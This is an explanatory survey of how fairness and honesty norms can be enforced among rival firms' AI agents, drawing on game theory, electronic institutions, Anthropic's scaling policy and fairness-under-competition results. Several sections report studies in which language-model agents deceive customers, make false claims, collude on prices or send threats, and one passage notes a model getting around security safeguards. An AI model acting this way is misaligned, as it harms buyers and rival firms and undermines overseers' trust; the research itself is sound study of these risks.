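# Enforcing fairness and social norms among competing AI agents: firms, mediators, platforms and regulators

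## Norms, competing agents and who can enforce

Norm enforcement among AI agents is the problem of getting software that acts for rival firms to follow rules of conduct when breaking them would be profitable. The firms may sell goods, set prices, negotiate contracts or decide who gets a loan. Each runs its own agent, nobody controls all of them, and an agent that isn't fully honest may well earn its owner more than one that is. Economists have long studied how the rules of a market can steer selfish behaviour, and by the 1990s computer scientists were writing laws for groups of programs with different owners. Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write a sales pitch, read a rulebook and look for loopholes in it.

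An agent here is an AI system that acts in a market or other shared environment on behalf of a firm or person. Such systems are already on sale. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases for subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Meta's Muse for Small Business works for sellers and connects to the shop software Shopify and the payment processor Stripe, but the owner must approve anything it publishes, sends or spends, according to *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse* (Mint, 2026).

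*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), a chapter on multi-agent systems, compares an agent to an accountant who prepares a government filing on behalf of a business. The business owner is still responsible for the filing. A fine on an agent is therefore a fine on its owner, and it does some good only if the owner changes the agent in response.

A norm is a rule about acceptable conduct, written or customary. Singh, Arrott and colleagues (2013) describe norms as standards of correct behaviour, including commitments, obligations and prohibitions. For language-model agents, a norm is usually a sentence in plain English. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) includes norms directly in the prompts of simulated marketing agents. These rules are adapted from Meta's advertising policies and include a ban on deceptive product claims.

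An environment is competitive when the agents' interests at least partly conflict. Ye and Steinhardt use a stricter definition, in which the total reward has a ceiling and one agent's gain comes at the others' expense, as when 64 simulated users vote on which posts they prefer. Most markets don't fit this stricter definition. For example, if all sellers lie, they can shrink the total trade they are competing for.

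### Two sellers

Take two firms, A and B, that sell the same kind of product through AI agents. Each agent can describe its product honestly or deceptively. The numbers are profits, with A's first.

| | B honest | B deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| A honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A deceptive | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both sellers are honest, they split the customers and earn 3 each. If only one lies, buyers choose the exaggerated product, so the liar earns 5 and the honest seller earns nothing. If both lie, neither has an advantage and buyers become wary, so each earns 1.

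If B is honest, lying raises A's profit from 3 to 5, and if B lies, it raises A's profit from 0 to 1. A does better by lying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both lie and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had been honest.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, write the condition as uᵢ(a\*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a\*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative aᵢ′, where uᵢ is the player's payoff, a\* is the full set of choices and a\*₋ᵢ is what everyone else chose. Mutual deception meets this condition because a seller who switches to honesty alone drops from 1 to 0. The other three outcomes don't, because an honest seller can gain by switching to deception alone, going from 3 to 5 if the other seller is honest and from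 0 to 1 if the other is deceptive.

In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all are worse off when all defect. This game has the payoff pattern of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example. It describes what a profit-maximising firm would want its agent to do, which may differ from what a language model does. Ye and Steinhardt point out that the usual assumption of rational players fails for language models, whose behaviour depends on training and prompting. In their simulated markets, agents further trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the norms far more often than agents further trained on good advice and secure code, though both faced the same rewards.

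The table leaves out the buyers, although they are the ones being lied to and part of the liar's 5 is their money. The sellers' profits add up to 6 when both are honest, 5 when one lies and 2 when both do. Buyers would probably accept that order, but only by coincidence. Suppose the numbers stay the same and the labels become "high price" and "low price". Two firms that keep their prices high earn 3 each, a firm that cuts its price alone takes the market and earns 5, and a price war leaves both with 1. The sellers face the same dilemma, but buyers now prefer the price war. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly measure social welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs, though they note that other objectives fit their framework. On this table, that measure would rate a cartel above a price war.

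### Where a constraint can sit

A single firm can enforce a norm on its own agents through a unilateral commitment, which is a constraint it imposes whatever its rivals do. For example, firm A might instruct its agent never to exaggerate and have staff check the copy. Firm B's best reply is still to lie, and A then earns 0.

The constraint can also come from a mediator, a third party that firms may choose to join. A mediator changes a game between others by acting for them, paying them, informing them or restricting their options. This appeals to A because A's honesty can depend on B's, but B can decline to join.

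A platform, through its rules, or a public regulator, through the law, can also enforce norms on everyone in the market, whether or not they agree. If a marketplace could remove all deceptive claims, only the top left cell of the table would remain, and both sellers would earn 3. Sellers who dislike a platform's rules can still move to another platform, but leaving a regulator's jurisdiction is usually harder.

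Mediators, platforms and regulators are all enforcers, third parties that make agents keep to norms. Ordinary commerce uses every kind. Noriega and colleagues mention government agencies, industry boards and third parties nominated by the traders, and observe that trade without such backing becomes rarer as the stakes rise. On eBay, the marketplace issues and enforces the rules. Where buyers and sellers simply find each other, as on Craigslist, rules against fraud still apply, but there is no ready way to enforce them.

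### Blocking an act or punishing it

Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible. A sanction is a penalty, such as a warning, a fine or removal from the market, that the enforcer imposes after detecting a violation. Noriega and colleagues credit this distinction to Jones and Sergot. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, restate it in terms of games, where regimentation deletes the violating move and punishment leaves it available but makes it irrational.

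How much an enforcer can regiment depends on what its own computers control. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank's software can prevent an account from being overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, a marketplace can refuse a listing that has no price but cannot make the seller ship the goods. Software mostly cannot prevent deceptive claims, because their truth depends on a physical product that it cannot inspect. A filter could block certain words, but an agent that writes fluent English could easily find others.

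That leaves sanctions, and the seller example shows roughly how large they must be. Suppose the enforcer catches a deceptive claim with probability p and charges a fine f, so a liar expects to lose pf. Against an honest rival, a seller earns 5 − pf by lying and 3 by being honest, so honesty is better once pf exceeds 2. Against a lying rival, the seller earns 1 − pf by lying and 0 by being honest, so honesty is better once pf exceeds 1. An expected fine above 2 therefore makes honesty the better choice whatever the rival does. If the enforcer catches one lie in ten, the fine must exceed 20, which is four times the most a liar can earn.

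A weaker fine can leave an honest firm worse off than no enforcement. When pf is between 1 and 2, a firm gains by lying against an honest rival but not against another liar. Leaving aside firms that choose at random, the game then has two equilibria, and in each, one firm lies while the other stays honest and earns nothing. Without an enforcer, the honest firm would have lied too and earned 1.

If the enforcer also mistakenly fines honest sellers with probability q, lying raises a seller's expected penalty by only (p − q)f. Grossi and colleagues similarly warn that norms lose their power to motivate if the system punishes without reason. They add that very high penalties also have a drawback, since an agent that has already incurred one has little reason to avoid further violations.

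Madmon and Tennenholtz treat a ban as the limiting case of a fine, one so large that nobody would choose to pay it. This is mathematically right, but in practice the software behind a ban must recognise the forbidden act before it happens, whereas a fine can be imposed later, once there is evidence. Grossi and colleagues describe the usual view that regimentation, which makes violations impossible, makes a system more predictable but less flexible. They see rule-makers' inability to foresee every circumstance as a reason to prefer punishment. Some norms cannot be regimented at all; a library, for example, cannot make it impossible to return a book late.

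They also describe an intermediate method that allows the act, checks a condition later and undoes the act if the condition fails. Their example is a tax regime that checks after three years whether someone who left the country has stayed away. A marketplace could similarly hold the buyer's payment until the goods turn out to match the description.

### Honesty, collusion and equal treatment

Honesty towards buyers is the easiest norm to find an enforcer for. A violation is one agent's act, and anyone who has both the claim and the product can check it without knowing what rival firms are doing. Both sellers in the table would earn more if someone made them both be honest, so they have a reason to invite an enforcer. A mediator or a platform might be able to enforce this norm.

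With collusion, by contrast, sellers have an interest in avoiding enforcement. In the pricing version of the table, an enforcer who keeps the firms competing lowers each firm's payoff by 2, so no firm will volunteer for it. In this game, a mediator who helps sellers keep their promises to each other is running a cartel. Enforcement therefore has to come from someone with authority over the firms, and it has to rely on evidence of what several firms do together, since a high price from one seller proves very little.

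Algorithmic collusion makes that evidence even harder to interpret. The term covers pricing or output choices by algorithms that keep profits above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. Repeated interaction makes it possible. In a single round the discounter earns 5 instead of 3, but if the rival's algorithm responds with cuts of its own, the discounter gets 5 once and then 1 a round, so after three rounds it has earned 7 instead of 9. Programs can monitor and respond to each other very quickly, and they can learn to do so by trial and error. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. Automated repricing was already widespread on Amazon's marketplace by 2016. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that separate programs using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for each possible action, can settle on prices above the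 competitive level without communicating. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that profit-seeking language-model firms divided product markets between them, again with no direct communication. The law has trouble with such cases because parallel conduct becomes hard to distinguish from agreement. Some of the apparent collusion may also be an artefact. The review cites work by Abada and Lambin (2023) that traces certain patterns to algorithms that explored their options poorly.

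Platforms are not necessarily neutral. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that harm consumers by separately learning complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, without any agreement to do so.

No single decision shows whether an agent treats groups equally. An enforcer has to compare rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants from each group that a lender's agent accepts. To compute those rates, the enforcer needs many decisions, some measure of creditworthiness, and data on group membership that the firm may not hold. Even if the rates look equal at every firm, groups can still have unequal chances across the market, so the enforcer may need records from all the lenders at once.

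### Social laws and electronic institutions

The idea of making laws for software agents began with robots. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) were thinking of a Stanford project to fill a building with 100 or so mobile robots, each with its own programmer. Having one person program all the robots was unrealistic, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would spend nearly all their time negotiating. So they proposed "social laws", restrictions that a designer fixes in advance and every programmer obeys. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, robots won't meet head-on and don't need to negotiate.

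Social laws can prevent collisions among robots moving on a square grid with n points on each side. Robots that cannot sense one another can all follow a single snaking loop through every point. This keeps them from colliding, but a trip to a nearby point may require touring the whole grid, which takes on the order of n² steps. If the robots can see one step away, a subtler law with one-way lanes and first-come-first-served junctions allows routes close to the best possible.

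These guarantees hold, as Shoham and Tennenholtz put it, "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Tennenholtz (1998) examined that assumption in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, because agents with different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. He defines a law as a restriction of each agent's choices to a permitted set. A law is useful if every agent can secure some target payoff as long as the others obey. It can be stable only if no agent could guarantee itself more by breaking it while the others obey.

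A law that guarantees each of the two sellers more than 1 must forbid both from deceiving, because a seller whose rival might lie can't count on more than 1. But when the rival is honest, a seller gets 5 by lying and 3 by being honest, so no stable law can guarantee both sellers more than 1. Honesty in this market therefore needs an enforcer who can change the payoffs or remove the option to lie. A rule that robots keep right needs no enforcer, because a robot that drives on the left when the others keep right only causes a crash.

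Researchers in Barcelona and elsewhere built software of the second sort, called electronic institutions. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, presents a design for settings where agents come from different developers, enter and leave at will, and cannot see one another's internal state. It was modelled on a Spanish fish market, an auction house with rules on who may trade, how to bid and when to pay. *AMELI*, by Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), describes a program that can run any such institution from a written specification. Each outside agent communicates only with a "governor" that the system assigns to it. The governor forwards the agent's messages to a manager program, which checks them against the rules and the current state of the trading, then delivers or refuses them. In one example run, the manager refused a buyer's bid for 0 units at 18 euros.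 Governors also keep track of debts, such as the payment an agent owes after accepting an offer.

Grossi and colleagues call AMELI a typical case of regimentation. It works on agents of any design because it doesn't need to see inside them, which almost no one policing rival firms' agents can do. But it suits rules about form and sequence. A governor can block a bid for zero units, but it would forward a well-formed message that passes off three-day-old fish as that morning's catch. For rules about meaning, Ye and Steinhardt use a second language model to check whether each agent's recent actions break the norms. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and where the two differed, the cheaper one tended to miss violations.

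## When one firm commits alone

A firm can write a rule for its own agents and apply it the same day, without waiting for a mediator or a regulator. In the two-seller market, such a rule ruins the firm that adopts it. The argument that real markets work the same way is that breaking a norm raises profit, so some rivals will break it, and that customers don't favour honest sellers because they can't tell which ones are honest. The firm that keeps the norm would then lose customers until it was too small to matter or gave the norm up.

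Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) makes a similar argument about ordinary firms, with child labour and corruption among its examples. When unethical conduct cuts costs, the firms that engage in it push prices down, which leaves their rivals with less profit to spend on behaving ethically. Shleifer thought competition might still improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct.

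### What honesty has to earn

Suppose buyers reward honesty, by paying more or by coming back, and this adds r to an honest seller's profit. If B lies, A earns r by being honest and 1 by lying, so A does better by being honest once r exceeds 1. If A is honest, B earns 5 by lying and 3 + r by being honest, so B becomes honest only once r exceeds 2. A penalty that buyers impose on liars has the same two thresholds. A reward between 1 and 2, like a weak fine, leaves A honest and B lying, but with the reward A earns r instead of nothing.

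A buyer who spots a lie often buys from the other seller instead, which rewards the honest firm and penalizes the liar at the same time. If a share k of buyers can spot the lie, the payoff of 5 is split so that honest A gets 5k and lying B gets 5(1 − k). A does better by staying honest when k is above one fifth, and B does better by giving up lying when k is above two fifths. A lone honest firm can therefore survive even when most buyers can't spot a lie.

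Reputation takes time to form, though. A seller facing an honest rival might earn 3 a round by being honest, or 5 a round by lying until buyers find out and nothing after that. Over ten rounds, honesty earns 30, and lying earns the same if buyers take six rounds to find out. A seller who plans to leave early, or who can reopen under another name, has little reason to worry about losing sales in the later rounds.

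Some people will pay more for a product that harms no one if they can tell which products those are. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao ran laboratory markets in which the cheaper way to make a product harmed a third party. Many buyers and sellers in Switzerland preferred the harmless version even at a higher price, and stronger competition among sellers did not generally change that. Harmful production was more common in the Chinese markets. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third party as buyers than when they made a similar choice outside a market.

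Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show what can happen when a market doesn't reward accuracy. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 100 units for each arithmetic question they answered. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent works from. When agents went bankrupt, new ones with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced them. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost 1 unit, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers never told the agents how the market paid, so no agent decided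 to cut corners. Because the markets differed in both the fine and the token charge, the experiment doesn't show how large a fine would have kept the careful agents in business.

Courts can penalize firms when buyers don't. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him and agrees, because the incentives are misaligned. Liability has a similar weakness in consumer sales, since few people sue over a purchase as small as a phone case, and damages, like fines, deter lying only if they are likely or large enough.

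An honest firm is also safer if it sells something its rival doesn't. A does better by staying honest than by lying if it keeps only a little more than a third of the 3 it would earn in an all-honest market. A specialist with loyal customers may manage that easily, but a reseller of identical chargers probably won't.

### Does lying win customers?

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training language models to please an audience makes them less honest. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In three simulated markets, the models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, election campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people, who compared two messages at a time and chose one.

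The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, has the model write competing messages about the same item and trains it on the one most of the audience preferred. The second, text feedback, does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for several kinds of harm.

The percentages in the table below are the share of messages with the harm. The figure in brackets is the commercial gain, which is how many percentage points above an even split the trained model gets when it competes with its untrained version.

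| Market and harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.41) | 7.23% (+3.04) |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.16) | 6.41% (+4.87) |
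| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.44) | 4.79% (+7.51) |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.82) | 5.53% (+2.43) |

Harm rose in every case except disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter under text feedback while the posts became more popular. Populist rhetoric in elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose for both models. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.26-point sales gain came with a 5.7 per cent relative rise in misrepresentation, while the 14.0 per cent rise came with a sales gain of 5.93 points.

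These figures are weaker evidence that lying increases sales than they first appear. Under text feedback, Llama misrepresented products in about 3 more pitches per 1,000, far too few to explain a gain of nearly six points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, or from exaggeration that the checker missed. The same caution applies to a test in which human participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any more.

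Suppose a firm discarded every pitch the checker flagged, 2.6 per cent of the total for this version of Llama. Even if all the replacements lost, the model would still win about 53 per cent of its contests with the untrained version. On these numbers, a firm would lose little by being honest, at least as far as the checker can detect honesty. El and Zou illustrate the difficulty of detecting it with pitches for a watch case. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", which is vague but hard to call false. After text feedback, the pitch described the material as silicone, which was not in the product description.

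The models in this experiment were instructed to stay truthful, but they broke that rule after being trained on whatever customers liked. This is the more worrying finding for a firm that commits alone, because it could abandon its norm in the same way without anyone deciding to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also got disappointing results from a ban on collusion that existed only in the prompt.

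In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents bid for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. The client saw only what the bidders said, not their true abilities. After one session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. With no guidance about honesty, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent. The other five models also won more and deceived more.

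The researchers conclude that deception wins, but lying alone was not enough. Before adapting, all six models deceived the client in at least 84 per cent of sessions and still won almost nothing. Agents that reflected on how to win honestly also did well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest, but around 40 per cent of these agents' turns still contained deception. Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that adapted without guidance.

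The best evidence that deception gives an advantage comes from nine scenarios the agents hadn't seen. Gemini and Qwen3-Max each won all nine when guided towards deception, while Qwen3-Max won 67 per cent when guided towards honesty. Unadapted agents won only 11 to 22 per cent. An honest approach may therefore need more rework for each new market. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their arena lacks the long-term reputational effects of real business, which an honest bidder would rely on.

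Ying and colleagues agree with El and Zou that agents adapting to competition usually deceive more. But neither study includes a seller that never lies, so neither shows whether such a firm would survive.

### What rivals' agents do

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that nobody had trained or told to win at any cost. They used Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation in which typically four agents each run a vending-machine business in the same place for a simulated year. The agents' instructions tell them to be profitable and don't mention deception or collusion. The researchers classified 2,583 emails that the agents sent each other in 20 simulations with 13 models.

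About 12.6 per cent of the agents' emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and every model sent at least one in half or more of its runs. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Classifiers built on two other companies' models gave overall rates of 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. A firm should therefore expect some rivals' agents to break norms even if their owners never ask them to.

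It is less clear how much of this is strategy. False claims made up about 65 per cent of the offending emails, and the main classifier did not confirm any intent to mislead in the available reasoning behind them. The researchers could read only summaries of the agents' reasoning, so they may have missed some cases of intent. Still, many of these claims could be mistakes about past payments and deliveries. The agents also made them to other sellers, so they are weak evidence of how honest the agents are towards customers.

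Li and colleagues also compared how 12 models performed alone and against competitors. Average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 in competition, and nine of the 12 models earned less when they had rivals. The comparison covers profit and survival but not honesty, so it can't confirm El and Zou's claim that competitive pressure makes models less honest. Other results fit that claim only in part. Agents low on stock were more likely to send offending emails, though the link was weaker with the other two classifiers. Agents with falling revenue were not detectably more likely to send them, but that test used only 196 emails. Offending emails also became rarer as the year went on.

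A lone honest firm has some reason for hope. The odds that an agent's next email would offend were 1.65 times as high if the agent had recently received an offending email from a counterpart. If this link is causal, an honest agent would get somewhat more honest treatment back, unlike in the two-seller table, where B lies whatever A does. However, the study is observational and covers only dealings between sellers.

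### Anthropic's pause pledge

AI developers compete too, and Anthropic has revised a voluntary commitment and named its competitors as a reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to putting specified safeguards in place if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that, under the new version, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

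Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates Anthropic's plans, which it will pursue regardless of others, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

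In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters disagreed about whether earlier writing about such commitments ever implied that one company would pause alone. Anthropic's current text nearly settles the question by describing the old commitment to reduce risk as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. Anthropic also notes there that the feared situation, in which one developer pauses and others race ahead, had not yet arisen. It gave way because it expected to lose ground, earlier than the argument against unilateral commitment requires.

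Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also found that its capability thresholds were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed them, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The risk also differs from that of deceptive selling, where A's customers benefit from its honesty even if B's customers don't. A developer that pauses alone may not make anyone safer if the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful.

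Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the safeguards it activated in May 2025 came at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in it. This is Anthropic's own account, and its rivals might have written frameworks anyway, but it suggests that a rival's best reply can depend on what employees and customers have come to expect.

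On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had nonetheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, although one morning's share price is weak evidence about customers or market share. OpenAI had also delayed training in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's pause was limited, since smaller-scale research continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*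 (UA.News, 2026), and Amodei argued that only a law could secure wide compliance.

### Promises others can believe

Even if A could prove that its agents will never lie, B would still lie in the two-seller market. A promise helps only if it depends on what B does. If A commits to being honest when B is honest and lying when B lies, B earns 3 by being honest and 1 by lying, so it picks honesty. This works only if A can see what B's agents do and B believes that A won't lie to get the 5 once B is honest. The threat is also a strange one for a firm with scruples, since A would punish B by lying to its own customers.

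One firm can make a promise like this, but the promise is no longer strictly unilateral. Anthropic's policy includes a milder version, with commitments meant to keep the company in line with its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. That confidence is hard to get because a firm normally can't inspect its rivals' work.

Buyers have reason to believe a promise if the firm would lose more than it gains by breaking it. A gains 1 by lying when its rival lies, so a refund guarantee would make A's honesty credible if the expected payout on false claims exceeded 1. Anthropic's pledge included no such penalty, and the company could amend it at will. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who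 presented the latest approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision led many outside observers to think Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some to conclude that no AI lab's safety commitments were worth anything. The second reaction also harms other firms, because if buyers learn to ignore promises of good conduct, the reward r shrinks for every firm that makes them.

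The new policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic promises to publish risk reports every three to six months, get outside review of them in some circumstances, and set public goals and grade itself against them. It says these goals are not hard commitments. Outsiders should find it easier to notice when the company falls short, but the only penalty is still harm to its reputation.

### What a firm can do by itself

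The clearest advantage of acting alone is speed. Anthropic had its stricter safeguards running in May 2025, but in February 2026 it was still complaining that safety had little traction in the US federal government. Anthropic also didn't need anyone else's agreement for its November delay.

A firm also doesn't need an outsider to watch its agents, because it already has their prompts, messages and accounts. Li and colleagues found 137 false claims about payments in the vending simulations, and the agents could have checked every one against the banking records available to them. Telling agents to check might not be enough, since in 73 per cent of these cases the agent had looked at its records within the previous simulated day. But the firm could use software to compare each payment claim with the bank ledger and block the email if they don't match. An outside enforcer would need access to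 every firm's ledger to do the same. However, outsiders have to take the firm's word that it runs the check.

A firm can also apply one rule to its agent wherever the agent trades, whereas a marketplace can police only what happens on its site and a regulator's powers mostly end at the border. A developer that trains honesty into a model can influence every business that uses it. However, the vending results suggest that this honesty may not last from one version to the next. Average rates of offending emails were similar for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at 11 to 15 per cent, but the typical spread among versions from the same developer was more than four times the spread between these averages. A business that chose its agent for good conduct would have to test it again after each upgrade.

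## Why fair firms can make an unfair market

Two groups can have unequal chances across a market even when every firm follows the fairness rule. A loan applicant mainly needs one lender to approve them, and their chance of getting that approval depends on how often the lenders turn down the same people.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, asked whether a system built from fair parts is itself fair. One of their examples can be retold with two colleges. Everyone in one group of students has a 75 per cent chance of getting into each college. In the other group, half the students are certain to get into each college and half have a 50 per cent chance, so the average is also 75 per cent and each college looks fair. But the chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75 per cent in the first group and 87.5 per cent in the second, because the same students in the second group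 have the lower chance at both colleges.

Dwork and Ilvento treat this case as something of a technicality, since applying to a second college brings individuals' chances closer together, from a range of 50 to 100 per cent to one of 75 to 100 per cent. They still warn that testing the parts alone can't reliably show whether a system is fair.

### Equal opportunity for a whole market

In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) study whether firms that are each fair make a fair market when they compete for the same customers. In their main model, two lenders each use a classifier, a program that decides which applicants get an offer and which are refused. A deserving applicant is one who would repay. Each lender makes mistakes, and its false-negative rate β is the share of deserving applicants it refuses.

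A lender satisfies Equal Opportunity (EO), a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, if it accepts deserving people in each group at the same rate. Its β is then the same for both groups. A market satisfies Equal Opportunity under Competition (EOC) if deserving people in each group are equally likely to get at least one offer. The EOC gap is the difference between the two groups' chances:

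EOC gap = |P(at least one offer, given deserving and in group 0) − P(at least one offer, given deserving and in group 1)|

Suppose both lenders have plenty of data on group 1 but very little on group 0, so each uses its own model for group 1 but they buy their predictions for group 0 from the same vendor. Every model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of deserving applicants, so each lender accepts 90 per cent of the deserving people in each group and satisfies EO. In group 0, both lenders reject the same 10 per cent, so applying to the second lender doesn't help. In group 1, the models' mistakes are independent, so both lenders reject only 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, of deserving applicants. Deserving people therefore have a 90 per cent chance of a loan in group 0 and a 99 per cent chance in group 1, which makes the EOC gap 0.09.

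The general rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let β₁ and β₂ be the two lenders' false-negative rates. Score a refusal of a deserving applicant as 1 and an offer as 0. A lender's scores then have an average of β and a standard deviation of σ = √(β(1 − β)), in both groups, because the lender satisfies EO. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the correlation between the two lenders' scores in group 0 and group 1. It is 0 if the lenders' refusals are independent and 1 if they refuse exactly the same people. From the definition of correlation, the share of deserving people in group 0 whom both lenders refuse is

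P(both refuse) = β₁β₂ + ρ₀σ₁σ₂

and group 1 has the same expression with ρ₁. A deserving applicant gets at least one offer unless both lenders refuse, so the EOC gap is the difference between these two shares. The β₁β₂ terms cancel, which leaves Proposition 1 of Gradwohl and colleagues:

EOC gap = σ₁ · σ₂ · |ρ₀ − ρ₁|

In the vendor example, σ₁σ₂ is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, ρ₀ is 1 and ρ₁ is 0, so the formula again gives a gap of 0.09. It also covers the two colleges, where σ₁σ₂ is 0.1875 and the correlation is one third in the mixed group and 0 in the uniform one. The gap there is 0.0625, the difference between 93.75 and 87.5 per cent. A gap can therefore arise without a vendor when the members of one group tend to succeed or fail everywhere.

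Accuracy limits the gap, which can't exceed β if both lenders have the same β and it is at most one half. The gap reaches β when the lenders refuse the same people in one group and never refuse the same person in the other. Adding lenders widens the gap in the vendor example. With n lenders it is β − βⁿ, because a deserving person in group 0 gets the same answer everywhere and so is refused by every lender with probability β, while for one in group 1 that probability is βⁿ. When β is 0.1, the gap barely grows, from 0.09 with two lenders to 0.099 with three. When β is 0.5, it grows from 0.25 with two lenders to about 0.47 with five.

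All this assumes that a second offer is worth nothing to someone who already has one. In an appendix, Gradwohl and colleagues let two offers be worth k times as much as one, which makes the gap in average benefit |k − 2| times as large. If k is 1.5, perhaps because a borrower can use one lender's offer to bargain with another, the gap in the vendor example halves. At k = 2 it disappears, and above 2 group 0 benefits more, since everyone in that group who gets one offer gets two. For most loans the second offer is surely worth less than the first, so group 0 still benefits less.

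### When lenders reach different people

A gap can also open if the lenders' mistakes are independent in both groups but one group has fewer lenders to choose from. Suppose each lender serves only some of the borrowers, and everyone has access to at least one. Let γ₀ and γ₁ be the shares of group 0 and group 1 that both lenders serve. If the lenders have the same false-negative rate, then Corollary 2 of Gradwohl and colleagues gives

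EOC gap = β(1 − β) · |γ₀ − γ₁|

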